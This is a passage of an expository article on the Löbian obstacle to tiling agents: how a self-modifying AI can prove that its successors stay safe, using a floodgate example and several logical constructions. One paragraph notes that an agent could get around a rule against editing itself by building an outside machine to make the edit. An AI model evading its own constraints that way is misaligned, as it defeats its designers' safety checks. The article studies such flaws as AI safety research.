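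Soares's report treats levers and successors uniformly by definition. It describes the world as a causal graph, a network of points joined by arrows that show which points influence others. An agent is a point whose output is a fixed function of its inputs, and it can build a successor if one of the points it influences can be another agent. A lever and a successor are therefore both points that the agent influences. Soares applies this to Botworld, a simulated grid where robots run on processors and can build other robots. The point for the same processor one time step later represents the robot's own next version, and the point for a different processor represents a newly built robot. In both cases, an agent that knows the rules of the grid well enough can prove that its chosen program will run there.

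Fallenstein and Soares count even leaving the code unchanged as choosing a successor, so every action their agents take also involves choosing one. An agent that closes the gate at noon and stays switched on could open it again at one o'clock, so a proof that the gate ends up closed has to cover what the agent will do later. The argument about the child therefore applies to any agent that makes more than one decision, even if it doesn't plan to build anything.

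Arbital makes a similar point about thinking. An agent that considers spending another minute on a problem is judging its future self, whose exact thoughts it cannot predict. A chess player able to reason about its own thinking would not take the extra minute if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered an agent with two separate rules. It may take an external action only if it has a proof that the action reaches G. It may change itself only if it has a proof that its successor will take an action only with a proof that the action satisfies these same two rules. The parent has to conclude only that its successor will have these proofs, not that they are true, so it needs the equivalent of line 1 but not line 2. It doesn't need ∅ either, because a successor that takes no action cannot break the rules.

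Having separate rules for internal and external changes requires a sharp boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. A new processor becomes part of the agent only when somebody plugs it in, so it is unclear which rule applies to plugging it in. If the internal rule forbids an edit, the agent might get around it by building an outside machine that makes the edit, because building the machine is an external action. The internal rule also doesn't require proof about what a rewrite does to the gate, so an agent can approve a series of rewrites without ever concluding that they leave the gate closed or where it was.

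One reader of the 2013 draft doubted that real systems would change themselves in the small steps that the tiling picture suggests, and thought they would more likely build a complete replacement for some part separately and then swap it in. Yudkowsky replied that some changes might well be large, but that there could also be many gains from small ones, and it would be nicer not to need a special case for them. The formalism applies either way, because the parent has to prove the same kind of statement about a child that differs from it by one line of code as about a child with an entirely new suggester. In both cases, the parent has to allow for the possibility that the child will do nothing.

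## Where does Löb's theorem still block the proof, and what gets around it?

Accepting ∅ lets a parent approve a child that may find nothing to do. The parent must still infer "this action leads to ∅ or G" from "T contains a proof that this action leads to ∅ or G", a step the floodgate derivation assumed. Löb's theorem blocks this inference when parent and child reason in the same theory.

### Löb's theorem in ten lines

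The proof relies on three facts about provability, which hold for any theory T that has mechanically checkable axioms and includes Peano arithmetic (PA):

- If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and T can reproduce it.
- T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Putting a proof of φ → χ together with a proof of φ gives a proof of χ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact again, but now as a theorem of T.

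It also relies on Gödel's trick for writing sentences that refer to themselves. For any φ there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). In English, L is "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

Suppose lever 7 at the floodgate floods the valley, and let φ be the false statement "if the child pulls lever 7, then ∅ or G". Assume T proves □φ → φ, so that a parent using T would trust a proof of φ by the child. Then T also proves each of the following.

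1. L → (□L → φ). This is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). Line 1 is a theorem, so by the first fact T proves that it is provable.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). This follows from line 2 by the second fact.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). This applies the second fact again, inside line 3.
5. □L → □□L. This is the third fact.
6. □L → □φ. This follows from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ. This follows from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
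8. L. Line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines L.
9. □L. Line 8 is a theorem, so the first fact applies.
10. φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

So T proves that lever 7 is safe. Lines 1 to 6 hold for every φ and are harmless, because they show only that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. The problem arises at line 7, which uses the assumption to infer φ from "φ is provable".

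For any particular lever, the parent can infer safety from the existence of a proof only if T already proves that lever safe. In that case the parent could have found the proof without the child. Fallenstein and Soares state a version of this for an unspecified action. If T proves that every action with a proof of safety in T is safe, then T also proves that every action is safe.

The goal-or-null criterion does not avoid this problem, because replacing G with ∅ ∨ G only changes φ, and the ten-line derivation works for any φ.

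Loosening the criterion further can make things worse. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered letting an action pass if it is safe or if it provably passes. If P(b) means "b passes", then P(b) holds exactly when b → (∅ ∨ G) holds or □P(b) holds. They intended any chain of such proofs to end in a proof of safety. But □P(b) → P(b) is true by the definition of P, so T proves it, and by Löb's theorem T then proves P(b) for every b. Every action therefore passes, including lever 7.

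### A weaker theory for each successor

A theory can prove a weaker one sound, so the simplest repair is to give the child a weaker theory than the parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, the parent uses T₇ and the child uses T₆. When the parent learns that T₆ proves an action safe, an axiom of T₇ lets it conclude that the action is safe. All of these theories are consistent if a certain very large infinite set exists, which is the usual assumption for showing that ZFC is consistent.

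However, this agent can rewrite itself only seven times. The agent with T₀ can still pull levers, but it cannot use the argument to approve another agent of its kind.

It could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, since a higher number takes hardly any more space to write down. It could even start with an infinite index, using a theory that contains the soundness schemas of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. This only postpones the choice, because the first child has to use some particular Tₙ, and the index decreases from there as before. Larger infinite ordinals allow more postponements, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

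Fallenstein and Soares count leaving the code unchanged as choosing a successor, so the index has to drop with every decision, whether or not the agent rewrites anything. At a thousand decisions a second, an index that starts at a million reaches zero in about 17 minutes. After that, the agent has to refuse rewrites even if they are as harmless as the ones it approved before.

Later agents can also prove fewer theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts the heads off a many-headed monster one at a time, and the monster grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player always wins, whatever the order of the cuts. PA can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. PA plus its own soundness schema can prove the general statement if the schema covers formulas with free variables. If a parent used the stronger theory and its child used PA, the parent could prove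 some actions safe that the child could not.

### A series that never runs out

Suppose instead that each Tₙ contains the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent using T₀ builds one that uses T₁, which builds one that uses T₂, and so on without end.

Will Sawin and Fallenstein proved at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 that a definition like this is legitimate, although it looks circular because each theory depends on the next and there is no base case. Stiennon writes in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies the definition.

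The theories in that sequence are inconsistent. Adding 1 to every index in a T₀ proof of a contradiction gives a T₁ proof of a contradiction. T₀ can prove this, and it can also prove that T₁ is consistent, since that is part of the soundness schema for T₁. T₀ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

Logicians had already met this problem when Gaifman asked whether an infinite computable sequence of theories could have each member prove the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit the answer to Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. Such sequences exist, even with theories that prove only truths. In any such sequence, one can verify individually that each theory proves the next one consistent, but PA cannot prove the general statement that they all do.

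Herreshoff found a way to build such links. Call a number n *clean* if it does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without one of its axioms. Tₙ then consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

clean(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ),

where □ₙ₊₁ means "provable in Tₙ₊₁". For any particular n, PA can decode the number and check whether it is such a proof. If ZF is consistent, the number always turns out to be clean. An agent that uses T₄₁ can therefore establish that 41 is clean, drop the condition and rely on the soundness of T₄₂. But PA cannot prove that every number is clean, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. The index-shifting argument needs the condition to hold all the way up, so it no longer goes through.

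This gives an unending chain of agents whose theories all contain PA. But T₀ can still prove that if every number were clean, a contradiction would follow. T₀ therefore proves that some number is not clean, which means that ZF is inconsistent. It also proves that 0 is clean, that 1 is clean, and so on for every specific number. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then T₀ is consistent but unsound. Its agents expect a contradiction in ZF to turn up eventually, but not at any number they can specify.

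A false belief about set theory can lead an agent that operates a floodgate to do harm. Suppose G is that the gate ends up closed, with no deadline, and the suggester proposes opening the gate fully, starting a program that tests 0, 1, 2 and so on for a contradiction in ZF, and closing the gate when the program finds one. T₀ proves that the program will find one, so it proves that the plan reaches G. The verifier accepts the plan, but the program never finds a contradiction, so the gate stays open and the valley stays flooded forever. If G required the gate to be closed by noon, the proof would fail, because the program can test only finitely many numbers by then and T₀ proves for each of them that it does not encode a contradiction.

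Albert Visser had used nearly the same condition in 1988, as Łełyk and Walsh recount, and those theories also prove falsehoods of the form "there is a number such that ...". A cleverer condition would not help, because of a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh. It concerns statements of the form "from some point on, this property always holds", where a computer can check whether the property holds at any given point. Call a theory reliable if every statement of this form that it proves is true. The theorem shows that an unending computable series of theories cannot all be reliable if each proves that the next is reliable. A theory with the next one's full soundness schema proves that the next is reliable. So every theory in an unending computable series of that kind is unsound. If one were sound, everything it proved would be true, including the soundness of the next, and the series from there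 on would contradict the theorem.

### An unknown number

The 2013 paper presents Fallenstein's construction, *parametric polymorphism*, alongside Herreshoff's. In Fallenstein's construction, parent and child use the same theory, and trusting the child weakens the conclusion slightly.

The theory, T_κ, is PA with an extra symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms don't specify. For each formula φ it has the axiom

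κ > 0 → (□φ → φ with κ − 1 in place of κ),

where □ means "provable in T_κ". If T_κ proves something about κ, and κ is not zero, then the same thing is true of κ − 1.

This is close to the schema that Löb's theorem rules out, so it needs a proof of consistency. The ordinary whole numbers satisfy all the axioms when κ is 0, because every new axiom begins with "κ > 0". Suppose they also satisfy the axioms when κ is n. Then everything T_κ proves is true when κ is n, because its theorems hold wherever its axioms do. The new axioms require only this when κ is n + 1, since κ − 1 is then n. Therefore κ can be any whole number.

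The action criterion has to change as well. An agent acting at time t may take action b only given a proof in T_κ of

b → (∅ or G at every time up to t + κ).

For the floodgate, this means the gate must be closed or as it was at every moment until t + κ. Suppose the parent acts at time t by building a child that will act at t + 1.

1. The child acts only on a proof that the outcome is ∅ or G at every time up to (t + 1) + κ.
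2. To rely on that proof, the parent has to replace κ with κ − 1. It may conclude that the outcome is ∅ or G at every time up to (t + 1) + (κ − 1).
3. That is t + κ, which is exactly what the parent's own criterion requires.

With t = 10 and κ = 5, for example, the parent has to guarantee safety up to time 15. The child guarantees it up to 16, and the parent loses one step by relying on the child's proof, which leaves 15. The end date moves forward by one each time an agent hands over to the next, which makes up for the lost step. With a fixed end date of κ, the parent would fall one step short. The axiom does not apply if κ is 0, but then the parent has to guarantee safety only up to time t, before the child has done anything.

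This reasoning doesn't depend on the value of t, so the child can approve a grandchild in the same way, and the chain can continue without end. People outside the system can draw a much stronger conclusion than the agent can. Every value of κ satisfies the axioms, so if the axioms about the environment are true, a proof of safety up to t + κ establishes safety up to t + 1, t + 1,000,000 and any other time, which means the gate is safe forever.

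The agent itself cannot reach that conclusion. It can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, since 0 is one of the possible values, so as far as it can tell, the guarantee it acts on might expire immediately. κ also doesn't correspond to anything in the world that the agent could find out about. The construction shows that such a chain of agents is possible, but it is hard to say what a real agent would believe if it believed T_κ.

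Weaver remarked that both 2013 constructions are clever but have "a nonstandard flavor", and thought this probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem fundamentally. Weaver's own version has the same flavour, since it uses an endless list of unknown numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each greater than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, but they can satisfy any finite part of the list, so the axioms are consistent. Weaver's numbers count layers of justification, whereas Fallenstein's κ counts steps of time. The first agent needs a proof that the action reaches the goal, with "it is justifiable to say that" repeated κ₁ times in front of the claim. The agent it builds needs one layer fewer, and relying on that agent adds the missing layer back. Weaver also had to assume that the second agent will act in some way, and suggested that one way to ensure this is to redefine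 the goal so that an exhaustive search that fails counts as acceptable, which is much the same concession as ∅.

### Trust about one kind of statement

The constructions so far are meant to let a parent trust its child about statements of every kind, but a parent at the floodgate only has to trust the child about statements of the form b → (∅ ∨ G).

At the December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein and Christiano found an unending series of theories that prove only truths. As Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines it, Tₙ is PA plus a single axiom:

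clean(n) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Here "clean" refers to contradictions in ZFC instead of ZF. As before, an agent can check that its own n is clean and drop the condition. Each theory then proves that the next one is consistent. This is weaker than proving that the next one is sound, since Herreshoff's theories show that a consistent theory can prove falsehoods.

For statements of one particular form, though, consistency is enough. They have the form

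for all l, ψ(k, l),

where ψ is *decidable*, meaning that a computer can work out whether ψ(k, l) is true for any given k and l. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved such a statement and it was false. Then there would be a counterexample, some particular l for which ψ(k, l) fails. Working this out is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any finite calculation as a proof. Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so it would prove both the statement and its negation, and would be inconsistent. Tₙ can follow this argument, and it proves Tₙ₊₁ consistent. So an agent using Tₙ can conclude that any statement of this form that Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

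A safety condition fits the form if the environment is computable. Let k be the number of a lever, and let ψ(k, l) be "if the child pulls lever k, then at every time up to l the gate is closed or as it was". We can check ψ(7, 300) by simulating the floodgate for 300 steps and looking at the gate after each step. "For all l, ψ(k, l)" means that pulling lever k never floods the valley. If lever 7 causes a flood at step 300, the simulation shows it, and no consistent theory that contains PA and an accurate description of the floodgate can prove lever 7 safe. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time l, the AI does not destroy the world".

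The goal-or-null criterion helps here if ∅ ∨ G must hold at every moment, because any violation then happens at a definite time and a finite calculation can detect it. A goal with a deadline, such as the gate being closed by noon, can also be checked with a finite simulation. But if "the gate will eventually close" is false, no finite simulation can show that, because after every step the gate might still close later. A consistent theory can therefore prove such a statement even though it is false, as Herreshoff's theories do with the program that searches for a contradiction.

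A rule that compares two actions can sometimes take the same form. Suppose an agent wants to show that an action earns at least as much as a default over the whole future, with later rewards counting for less and less. Fallenstein and Soares restate this as the claim that, for every pair of finite times, what the action has earned by the first time plus the most it could earn afterwards is at least what the default has earned by the second. If the rewards are computable, checking each pair takes only a finite calculation.

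The theories still have to be shown consistent, and Fallenstein's proof of this also shows what the condition "clean" is for. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction in it. The extra axiom of Tₙ would then have a false condition, so Tₙ would prove no more than PA. Tₙ₋₁ would be equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", Tₙ₋₂ would add the consistency of that theory, and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves all these theories consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

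Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this and would therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The rest of the series is then consistent as well, because each theory proves the next one consistent, and when a consistent theory containing PA proves a consistency statement, that statement is true.

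If ZFC were inconsistent, the series would be a finite chain of ever weaker theories ending in PA. An agent would reach a number that failed the check and could not approve another successor, but none of its theories would have proved anything false. To avoid relying on ZFC, one can replace "a contradiction in ZFC" with "a contradiction in T₀" in the definition. Fallenstein shows that one then only needs to believe that PA is consistent, that PA plus the statement "PA is consistent" is consistent, and so on.

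Later theories in the series are somewhat weaker, because each theory proves that the next is consistent, which the next cannot prove about itself. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its *proof-theoretic ordinal*. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same one. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have the same ordinal as PA from the start, but had not had time to check.

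This seems the most satisfactory of the four repairs. The chain doesn't end, the agents believe nothing false, and the criterion has a definite meaning. However, the parent can trust its child only about certain statements, and later work has shown how far this range can extend. Łełyk and Walsh cite an unending series whose theories each prove the next one right about all statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", where a computer can check the part after "such that". "Every time the water rises, the gate later closes" has this form. Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem rules out extending this to all statements of the form "from some point on, the gate stays closed". Łełyk and Walsh's own results concern series that no computer can generate. Some of these get past the limit, depending on how one encodes them, but an agent could hardly use one, because it has to know which theory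 to install in its successor.

### Leaving out the inference

The split criterion for internal and external changes avoids Löb's theorem because the parent only has to show that its child will have proofs, and never infers that their conclusions are true. *Working through a small tiling result* uses this idea to get a program to approve itself by proving that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Its author credits the idea to a forum comment from 13 years earlier and expects the approach to be brittle.

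People who believe that T is sound, such as the designers, can still conclude that every agent in such a chain is safe. However, the agents can never improve on T, because the internal rule requires proofs in T specifically and a rewrite that added a new axiom would violate it. An agent could justify changing the rule only by judging that the new axiom is true, and the rule was meant to make such judgements unnecessary.

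Weaver suggests that the second agent only prove theorems and never act. The parent then doesn't have to approve all of the second agent's future decisions in advance. It only has to know what to do when the second agent reports a proof. Weaver shows that letting "A is provable" permit whatever A permits is too narrow a rule, because the parent might be able to prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half.

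Weaver avoids this obstacle by adding a predicate for *assertibility*. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The resulting system can prove that every theorem is assertible, but not that every assertible statement is true, so it does not contain the schema that triggers Löb's theorem. The agent treats "A is assertible" as permission to do whatever A permits. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible.

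In a suggester-verifier agent, a theorem prover that never acts is a suggester. Applied to self-modification, Weaver's proposal would let the agent keep improving its suggester while leaving its verifier unchanged. This may be a worthwhile tradeoff, since most of the intelligence is in the suggester. But it doesn't entirely remove the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, because an agent that keeps running still has to trust its own later decisions, which it will make using the same theory.

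Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries changing the logic of belief. The ten-line proof also works with "the agent believes" in place of "T proves" if the agent can consider self-referential sentences and belief obeys the three facts about provability. The third fact becomes *positive introspection*: if the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. The standard logics of knowledge and belief all have this property, and Ahrenbach shows that they fail for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. The paper offers two replacements that drop positive introspection. In one, an agent may believe φ only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows φ.

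An agent that uses a proof checker cannot drop the third fact, which holds for provability in any theory that contains PA. Both replacements also keep the rules that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem, and these two rules lead to a contradiction even without positive introspection. The contradiction comes from the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it. But this argument proves the sentence, which makes it a theorem, so the agent does know it. Ahrenbach's rules for belief avoid this contradiction, but they don't let a parent infer "this lever is safe" from "my child believes that this lever is safe".

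## What changes when an action must match a fallback policy?

Under the goal-or-null criterion, an outcome is either acceptable or forbidden. Closing a floodgate most of the way neither reaches the goal nor leaves things unchanged, so it is forbidden, just as flooding the valley is. In their 2014 version, Fallenstein and Soares kept the suggester and the verifier but gave outcomes numerical values. The suggester must now prove that an action's expected value is at least that of a default action.

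### The new test

The agent makes one observation o and then takes one action a, each from a finite list. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation. The agent comes with a *fallback policy*, written f here, so f(o) is its default action after observing o. The function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility of taking action a after observing o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier allows a only given

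T ⊢ EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)),

a proof in T that a is at least as good as the default. If the suggester offers no valid proof, the agent carries out f(o).

EU contains nearly everything the agent assumes about its environment, including how likely each possible environment is. The agent only needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory. Nobody has to be able to compute EU, because one can often prove that one quantity is at least as large as another without calculating either. For example, someone who holds all of Bob's lottery tickets and one more has at least Bob's chance of winning, even if nobody knows what that chance is.

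Requiring an action to match a fallback policy is still a threshold criterion, but it permits gambles. Suppose a flooded valley is worth 0, a half-open gate 0.4 and a closed gate 0.9, and the fallback is to leave the gate half-open. Pulling a lever that is equally likely to close the gate or flood the valley has an expected utility of 0.45, so it passes. The goal-or-null criterion would block this action, because nobody can prove that it leads to ∅ or G.

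Fallenstein and Soares connect their design with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's wish for an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is responsible for the benefit, and the comparison with a fallback such as "do nothing" is supposed to prevent the destruction. As the lever example shows, the comparison prevents destruction only if the utility function makes destruction bad enough. If a half-open gate were worth 0.99 and a closed one 1, the verifier would reject any lever with more than a 1% chance of causing a flood.

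In return, the agent can act when no outcome is certain. In the register game, the possibility that a cosmic ray might flip a bit ruled out every proof that write(2, 6) leads to ∅ or G. Suppose the chance of a harmful flip is one in a million. Then write(2, 6) has an expected payoff of about $19.999, against at most $0 for leaving the registers alone, and a proof of that comparison is easy to find. The designers fix the probabilities beforehand as part of the definition of EU, so the proof is as certain as before.

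For a moving car, the fallback could be to brake. But a bad fallback makes the guarantee weak. If f opened the gate fully and flooded the valley, f's expected utility would be 0, and every possible action would pass.

### When the action builds a successor

Now suppose that action a would replace the agent with a successor. The successor will observe o′ with probability P′(o′) and then take the action π′(o′) that its policy π′ assigns. Fallenstein and Soares also include a probability P′(∗) that the successor never gets to observe and act as its program specifies, perhaps because somebody has unplugged it. EU′(o′, a′) is the expected utility if the successor observes o′ and takes a′, and EU′∗ is the expected utility if it fails in this way.

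The successor is another suggester-verifier agent, with its own fallback policy f′ and a theory T′. Its parent needs three assumptions, all of them provable in T. One is about accounting:

EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)),

where Σ here means the sum over all possible observations o′. Building the successor is worth the average of what happens afterwards, weighted by how likely each case is.

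Another compares the two fallback policies:

P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

If the successor did nothing except follow its fallback policy, building it would still be at least as good as the parent's own default.

The remaining assumption is that T′ is sound. For every formula φ about a number n,

for every n, □′φ(n) → φ(n),

where □′ means "provable in T′". The variable n lets the parent apply this without knowing what the successor will see or do. There are finitely many observations and actions, so a single number can code any pair of them, and φ(n) can be the statement that the action in the pair is at least as good as the successor's fallback.

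Given these assumptions, the parent can reason as follows.

1. For every o′, either π′(o′) is the fallback action f′(o′), or T′ proves that EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)). The parent gets this from the successor's code.
2. If T′ proves the inequality, then the inequality is true. This is the soundness assumption.
3. If π′(o′) is the fallback action, both sides of the inequality are the same number, so it is true in that case too.
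4. So for every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).
5. Taking the weighted average over all o′, and adding P′(∗) · EU′∗ to both sides, gives EU(o, a) ≥ P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)). The left side comes from the accounting assumption.
6. By the fallback assumption, the right side of line 5 is at least EU(o, f(o)). So EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

Line 6 is what the parent's verifier requires, so the parent may build the successor. Löb's theorem blocks line 2 if T′ is the same theory as T. The rest of the argument is ordinary arithmetic.

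### A successor with a water gauge

Suppose the parent's fallback at the floodgate is to leave the gate half open, which is worth 0.4. The parent could build a child with a gauge that is equally likely to show low or high water, with no chance of a breakdown. If the water is low, the child's fallback is to turn a hand crank that lowers the gate slightly, which is worth 0.5. If the water is high, its fallback is to leave the gate alone, which is worth 0.4.

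Once the child is running, its suggester finds that lever 41 closes the gate when the water is low, and proves that using the lever then is at least as good as turning the crank. It finds nothing to propose when the water is high.

| Gauge reading | Child's fallback | What the child does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Building the child is worth 0.65. The parent doesn't know about lever 41 and can't calculate this value, but it can prove that the child will do at least as well as its fallback, which averages 0.45. Because 0.45 is more than 0.4, the parent approves.

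The comparison uses only the average, so a child whose fallback was worth 0.6 at low water and 0.2 at high water would also pass, with an average of exactly 0.4, even though its fallback would be worse than leaving the gate alone half the time.

### Why "at least as good" is enough

In the goal-or-null derivation, the parent had to allow for a child that finds nothing to do, and ∅ covered that case. Here line 3 covers it. The relation ≥ is *reflexive*, meaning every number is greater than or equal to itself, so a fallback action always passes its own test.

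The relation ≥ is also *transitive*, so if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z. Line 6 uses this to link what the child does to the parent's fallback by way of the child's fallback. A grandparent can add another link by proving that the parent will do at least as well as the parent's fallback, and that the parent's fallback is at least as good as the grandparent's. Under the goal-or-null criterion, the corresponding step was simplifying ∅ ∨ (∅ ∨ G) to ∅ ∨ G. In both designs, the requirement is the same for a long line of descendants as for a single one.

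A strict inequality would break this. Soares describes the test in words as a proof that the action gives "more expected utility" than the fallback, but the formula in the same report uses ≥, and the proof depends on it. Under a rule with >, the gauge-reading child would still pass, because 0.45 is greater than 0.4, but a child with the same fallback as its parent would fail. The parent could not rule out that the child would find nothing and fall back, which would make building it only as good as the default. The agent could therefore approve a successor only if it also had a better fallback, and it could never approve a copy of itself.

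With ∅ as the fallback, the standard could not rise, because every agent in a goal-or-null chain works to the same condition. In the 2014 version, the designers or the agents can improve the fallback from one generation to the next, and the test then preserves the improvement, at least on average, so a child that can already turn the crank needs a better reason to try something else than its parent did.

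### Agents as points in a graph

The fallback assumption concerns what would happen if the successor took its fallback action, even when it will actually do something else. Fallenstein and Soares supply a function EU′ to evaluate this, and assume that it fits with EU as the accounting assumption requires. They don't derive either from a description of the world.

Soares's report on causal graphs fills this in. The agent is a point A in the graph, the successor is a point A′ that A influences, and U is the utility. The expression do(A := a) stands for reaching into the graph and setting A to a, while every other point keeps following its usual rule. The test becomes

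E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := f(o))],

where E[U | ...] is the average utility under the stated conditions and O is the point that supplies the agent's observation. To find out what the successor's fallback is worth, one sets A′ to the fallback action in the same way and reads off the average.

With these definitions, the accounting assumption no longer has to be assumed separately, because it follows from the structure of the graph and the ordinary rules for averages. Soares's first proof has four conditions. The parent must prove that the successor acts only on its fallback or on a proof in T′, that its fallback is good enough, that T′ is sound, and that action a is certain to install the intended program at A′. The second proof has only three conditions, because it drops the certainty about installation and includes the chance of failure in the comparison of fallbacks.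 MIRI's announcement of the report quoted Soares as saying that the translation was done in a way that simplifies the conditions for tiling.

P′(∗) also gets a concrete meaning, the probability that installing the program fails. Suppose installing the gauge-reading child fails 10% of the time, and every failure floods the valley. The child's fallback is then worth 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, which is still above 0.4, so the parent builds the child. If installation fails 20% of the time, the fallback is worth only 0.36 and the parent refuses. But the child would have found lever 41, so building it was worth 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52. The parent turned down an improvement because it could count only the value of the child's fallback.

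This is a numerical version of the limitation in the goal-or-null criterion, which also ignored the quality of the child's suggester. Under that criterion, a parent lost nothing by ignoring it if the child was otherwise acceptable. Here, any real loss or risk from building the child is subtracted from the fallback's value, so an agent of this kind will tend to refuse risky upgrades whose only benefit is better suggestions.

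Soares calls these agents *meliorizing* because they depart from their current plan only for one they have shown to be at least as good. Agents can also tile without proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility, though they admit that one theorem derives the agent's trust in itself almost directly from the assumption that its separate decisions are well coordinated.

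### Rewards that fade with time

We still need a theory that satisfies the soundness assumption. Fallenstein's infinite sequence of sound theories lets an agent trust its successor about statements of the form "for all l, ψ(k, l)", where a computer can check ψ(k, l) for any given k and l. A comparison between two expected utilities does not generally have this form, because the definition of expected utility can use anything in set theory.

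Fallenstein and Soares get around this by splitting the utility into rewards at separate time steps. Let u(a, t) be the expected reward at step t if the agent now takes action a, again between 0 and 1. Each step has a *discount factor* γₜ, a weight that says how much a reward at that step counts, and the weights for all future steps add up to a finite number c. The suggester now has to prove that the weighted total for a is at least the weighted total for the fallback action:

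γ₀u(a, 0) + γ₁u(a, 1) + ... ≥ γ₀u(f(o), 0) + γ₁u(f(o), 1) + ...

Both sides are infinite sums, so a computer can't check the inequality by adding them up. But one can restate it in terms of finite sums. For every pair of times m and n,

(what a earns up to m) + (all the weight after m) ≥ (what the fallback earns up to n).

The weight after m is the most that a could earn from then on, since no reward exceeds 1. It equals c minus the weights up to m, so a computer can find it without adding infinitely many terms.

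The two statements are equivalent. If a does at least as well as the fallback, the left side of the restated version is never less than a's full total and the right side is never more than the fallback's, so the inequality holds for every pair. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every pair, then a does at least as well as the fallback, because as m and n grow, the weight after m shrinks to zero and both sides approach the full totals.

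For example, suppose the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. The fallback leaves the gate half open and earns 0.4 at every step, for a weighted total of 0.8. A slow lever floods the valley at steps 0 and 1, then keeps the gate closed and earns 0.9 per step, for a weighted total of 0.45. To refute the claim that the lever is at least as good, take m = 1 and n = 1. After steps 0 and 1, the lever has earned nothing and can earn at most 0.5 more, while the fallback has already earned 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

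If a claim of this kind is false, it fails for some pair of times, and a finite calculation can show that it does. If the rewards, the weights and c are all computable rational numbers, a parent using one theory in the series can trust every comparison its successor proves in the next theory. Fallenstein and Soares report that this leads to a successor theorem like the one above, but they leave out the details.

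### The button nobody presses

Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed eventually and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, which is worth 1, or wait, which leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step, with its code unchanged. Its fallback policy is to press the button.

What Fallenstein and Soares call the *procrastination paradox* appears when an agent may trust its own theory completely. Suppose the agent's theory, T, contains its own soundness schema. Like a person deciding each weekend whether to tidy the garage, the agent considers waiting and reasons about what it will do at the next step.

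1. At the next step, I will either press the button or wait.
2. If I press it, waiting now will have been worth 1.
3. If I wait, I will have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. My theory is sound, so that will be true, and waiting will be worth 1.
4. So waiting now is at least as good as pressing now.

The argument is the same as the successor derivation, except that the successor is the agent itself. The suggester writes the argument out as a formal proof, the verifier accepts it, and the agent waits. At the next step the situation and the proof are the same, so the agent waits again and never presses the button.

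The mistake is in line 3. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next action is worth. If that action is also to wait, we learn only that waiting is worth as much as waiting, which is true whether its value is 0 or 1. The agent concludes that the value is 1 because it trusts the proof at the next step, which relies in turn on the proof at the step after that.

If the agent uses ZFC instead, this argument for waiting fails, because by Löb's theorem ZFC cannot prove line 3 as a general principle. The verifier receives no valid proof, so it lets the fallback run, and the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". The same limitation that kept the agent from approving harmless rewrites stops it from putting off the button press here, so a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox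 back.

It also matters that the fallback is to press. If it were to wait, the suggester could still prove that pressing is at least as good, since no outcome is worth more than 1. But a bad suggester could stay silent, and the agent would wait forever without reasoning incorrectly.

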